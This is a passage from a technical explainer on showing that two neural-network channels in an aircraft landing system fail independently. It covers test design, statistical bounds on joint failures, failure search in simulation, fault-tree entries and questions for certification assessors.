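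*Formal and Practical Elements* describes precautions that suit a joint test well. A separate certification team holds the test images, and no landing has images in both the training and test sets. When the team finds failures, it tells the developers what kind of situation caused them but does not share the images. If the developers had the images, they could train on them, and the test set would no longer measure how the network handles new landings.

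The same paper shows that many images can provide little independent evidence. Its test set contains 3,488 images from only nine flights. If 3,488 independent trials produced no failure, the failure rate would probably be below about one in 1,200. If each flight counts as one trial, nine trials without a failure show only that the rate is probably below 28%.

Simulation can supply more landings, but it can't test whether two channels fail independently if the programmer has made them independent. This happens when the simulator samples the weather for the camera and, separately, an error for the satellite receiver. To test independence, the simulator has to generate both channels' inputs from the same scene. In an earlier example, a taxiing aircraft reflected the radio beam and hid part of the runway edge, so the simulator must reproduce both effects on the same landing.

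### Counting by condition

The engineers also need the true position on every landing, from a source that neither channel uses. They can then group the 180 joint errors by condition. The invented results below include the number of joint errors expected if the networks erred independently within each condition.

| Condition | Landings | Errors of each network | Joint errors expected | Joint errors counted | Joint error rate |
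|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 90,000 | 450 | 2 | 3 | 0.003% |
| Low sun | 8,000 | 200 | 5 | 7 | 0.09% |
| Snow | 2,000 | 350 | 61 | 170 | 8.5% |
| All | 100,000 | 1,000 | 68 | 180 | 0.18% |

Snow accounts for 2% of the landings and 94% of the joint errors. Part of the excess arises because snow is hard for both networks, as Eckhardt and Lee's model predicts. This shared difficulty raises the expected number of joint errors from 10 to 68. Nearly all the remaining excess is in the snow row, where the networks err together far more often than their separate error rates explain. The engineers should check those 170 landings for a more specific cause, such as a ploughed strip beside the runway.

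In its worked procedure for a single model, EASA similarly asks applicants to find the parts of the operational design domain where errors are high and then propose a limitation or a change to the architecture. An engineer can compare the results for two networks to find the conditions where both have high errors.

The overall rate of 0.18% depends on how often it snows. For an airline with snow on 10% of its landings and correspondingly fewer clear ones, the rate would be about 0.86%. For a certified system the average may not matter, because the FAA usually assigns a probability of 1 to conditions for which an aircraft is designed. A manufacturer that wants approval to land on snowy runways would therefore have to defend the 8.5% rate for snow.

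The engineers could instead exclude snowy runways from the permitted conditions. *Formal and Practical Elements* gives a similar example, in which a single runway detector misses its target of 10⁻⁴ per approach. One remedy it suggests is to use the detector only within 2 nautical miles of the runway, where it performs better. This is legitimate if the aircraft can reliably enforce the limit. A snow restriction is harder to apply than a distance limit, which is easy to measure, because someone has to decide whether a dusting of snow counts as a snowy runway. The engineers also need new test landings. They chose the remaining conditions because the old results there looked good, so those results are likely to overstate performance.

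### Bounding what the count can show

The 3/n bound used earlier for service data also holds for joint failures. If their true rate is r, the chance of seeing none in n independent landings is (1 − r)ⁿ, or approximately e⁻ⁿʳ, which falls to 5% when n × r is about 3. Each joint failure that engineers do see raises the bound:

| Joint failures seen | 95% upper bound | Landings needed to show 10⁻⁷ |
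|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 30 million |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 47 million |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 63 million |
| 5 | 10.5/n | 105 million |

The bound applies to each condition separately. The three joint errors in 90,000 clear landings give an upper bound of about 9 × 10⁻⁵, nearly three times the measured rate. To show 10⁻⁷ in each of ten conditions, the manufacturer would need 30 million landings in each.

Images from one landing are not separate trials, so the bound depends on the number of landings. If neither network ever fails in 60,000 landings, the bound is 3/60,000, or 5 × 10⁻⁵. At 20 images per second, the last 25 seconds of each landing yield 500 images, or 30 million in total. An applicant who counted each image as a trial might claim 10⁻⁷, which is 500 times lower than the evidence supports. Landings can also be too alike to count separately, as when forty aircraft land on the same runway during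 one snowstorm and their cameras all record the same snowbank.

A joint failure during testing is much more informative than the absence of one. If two channels failed together on one landing in a billion, the chance of seeing any joint failures in 300,000 landings would be about 0.03%. One joint failure in a test of that size should therefore be enough to reject the claimed rate, unless the engineers can show that the test was at fault.

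### Why no test reaches one in a billion

In their 1993 paper, Butler and Finelli explained why testing cannot establish the reliability of life-critical software. By the rule above, showing a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour takes three billion hours of testing without a failure. A thousand test rigs running day and night would need about 340 years. Butler and Finelli also rejected reliability growth models, which extrapolate from how failures become rarer as developers fix faults.

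Redundancy does not avoid the problem, because confirming by experiment that two programs are independent at that level takes about as long as testing whether the pair meets the final figure.

The practical difficulty is slightly different for neural networks. Engineers can replay recorded landings on many computers at once, so running time is no longer the obstacle, but they lack tens of millions of different landings with known true positions.

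### Searching for failures instead of waiting for them

If failures are rare, engineers can search for them deliberately and then correct the estimated failure probability for the bias this introduces. Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, did this with a neural network that detects runways. They varied the glide slope angle and the distance to the runway in a flight simulator and recorded whether the network missed the runway.

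After each round of tests, the program fits a statistical model that takes little compute to run and predicts success or failure at untested combinations of angle and distance. It then picks three new test points: one where the prediction is most uncertain, one on the predicted boundary between success and failure, and one inside the predicted failure region. It favours combinations that are likely in operation, but does so less for the first two kinds of point as the search goes on.

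The final step estimates the failure probability from a grid of 250,000 points:

P(failure) ≈ (total likelihood of the points predicted to fail) / (total likelihood of all the points).

In 999 simulator runs, the program found 571 failures and estimated a failure probability of 5.8 × 10⁻³. At that estimated rate, random sampling would have found about 6 failures in the same number of runs. On three artificial problems with known answers, the program's estimates after 999 runs were within 1% of the true values.

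These estimates depend on an assumed description of normal operation, as Moss and colleagues stress. They gave the glide slope a bell curve around 3 degrees with a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees, whereas *Formal and Practical Elements* used 0.3 for the same kind of detector. If a pair of channels fails only on approaches steeper than 5.5 degrees, a standard deviation of 0.5 implies that both fail on about 3 × 10⁻⁷ of approaches, while 0.3 implies about 4 × 10⁻¹⁷. An analyst could therefore meet any target by choosing a narrow enough curve. Real flight data would help in the middle of the curve but would be of little use at such extremes.

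Both papers report the same failure probability, 5.8 × 10⁻³, which is odd because their curves differ and one search stopped after 33 rounds while the other ran for 333. The number is best treated as an illustration of the method.

The study also defines failure as failing to detect the runway. A landing system would detect that it had no runway to measure from, so this is mostly a loss of availability. For the landing camera, engineers would have to define failure as a wrong position, and for a pair, as a wrong position that the partner also fails to detect.

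The search could work well for joint failure because it needs only a yes-or-no result from each run. Describing the operating conditions is harder. Moss and colleagues used two variables and expected the method to extend to more, but a pair can fail together because of a combination of snow, lighting, runway markings and satellite conditions. The estimate omits any cause that nobody includes as a variable. The simulator also has to match reality, and Moss and colleagues suggest flying a selection of the safe test points to compare the results.

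### Carrying the figure into the fault tree

To include dependence, the analyst adds an event for shared causes beside the usual AND gate. The result has the same form as Littlewood and Rushby's bound:

P(undetected wrong position) ≈ P(network wrong) × P(cross-check misses it) + P(shared cause).

Suppose the network is dangerously wrong on 10⁻⁴ of landings and the cross-check independently misses an error with probability 10⁻⁵. The product is 10⁻⁹, the limit for a catastrophic failure condition. The manufacturer then records 300,000 independent landings without a joint failure, so the joint rate is probably below 10⁻⁵. If the analyst enters this bound for the shared cause, the fault tree gives about 10⁻⁵. That would satisfy the limit for a major failure condition but is 10,000 times the catastrophic limit.

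Entering only the product would give the desired figure, but the test would not support that figure. Three hundred thousand clean landings would be expected if the failure probability were 10⁻⁹, but they would also be unsurprising if it were 10⁻⁶. To claim a figure below the tested bound, the manufacturer has to argue from the design, addressing each listed cause. A monitor simple enough to be possibly perfect can strengthen that argument. The manufacturer should then present the tested bound and the argued figure separately, so the authority can see how much the claim depends on each.

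The analyst must also avoid taking credit twice for the rarity of a condition. A joint rate measured across all weather already reflects how rarely it snows, so it should not be multiplied by the probability of snow.

The figure needs checking after the aircraft enters service. EASA asks applicants to decide in advance what data to record, which thresholds to watch and how often to evaluate them. It suggests repeating the original safety analysis with the new data. For two networks, engineers have to compare both outputs with an independent record of the aircraft's actual position, at least on a sample of landings, because a log of disagreements misses cases where both networks make the same error.

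### Questions for the assessor

An assessor can test most claims of independence with the questions below. Any answer in the right-hand column should be enough to reject the claim as it stands.

| Question | Answer that should fail the claim |
|---|---|
| What limit do you claim on joint failure, and per what? | A correlation, or the accuracy of each channel by itself |
| Which shared causes did you look for? | "The teams worked separately", with no list |
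| How many independent landings did you test? | A number of images |
| Where did the true positions come from? | The software that labelled the training images, or a sensor that one of the channels uses |
| Who chose the test landings? | The developers, or anyone who had used the same landings to set the comparator's threshold |
| What is the joint failure rate in the worst condition? | Only an average, or a figure that leaves out a bad condition without new tests |
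| In simulation, what links the two channels' inputs? | Separate random draws for each channel |
| What did you enter in the fault tree? | The product of two failure rates, with nothing for shared causes |
| What supports the figure below the tested bound? | Different network designs or suppliers, with no evidence about their errors |
| What has changed since the test? | Either network has been retrained, and nobody has repeated the joint test |
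| How would you notice a shared error in service? | The comparator would raise an alarm |

If the independence claim fails, the manufacturer has to treat the two channels as one, because the FAA counts failures as a single failure unless the applicant shows that they are independent. For a catastrophic failure condition, that rules out the design until the manufacturer adds another channel or produces better evidence.
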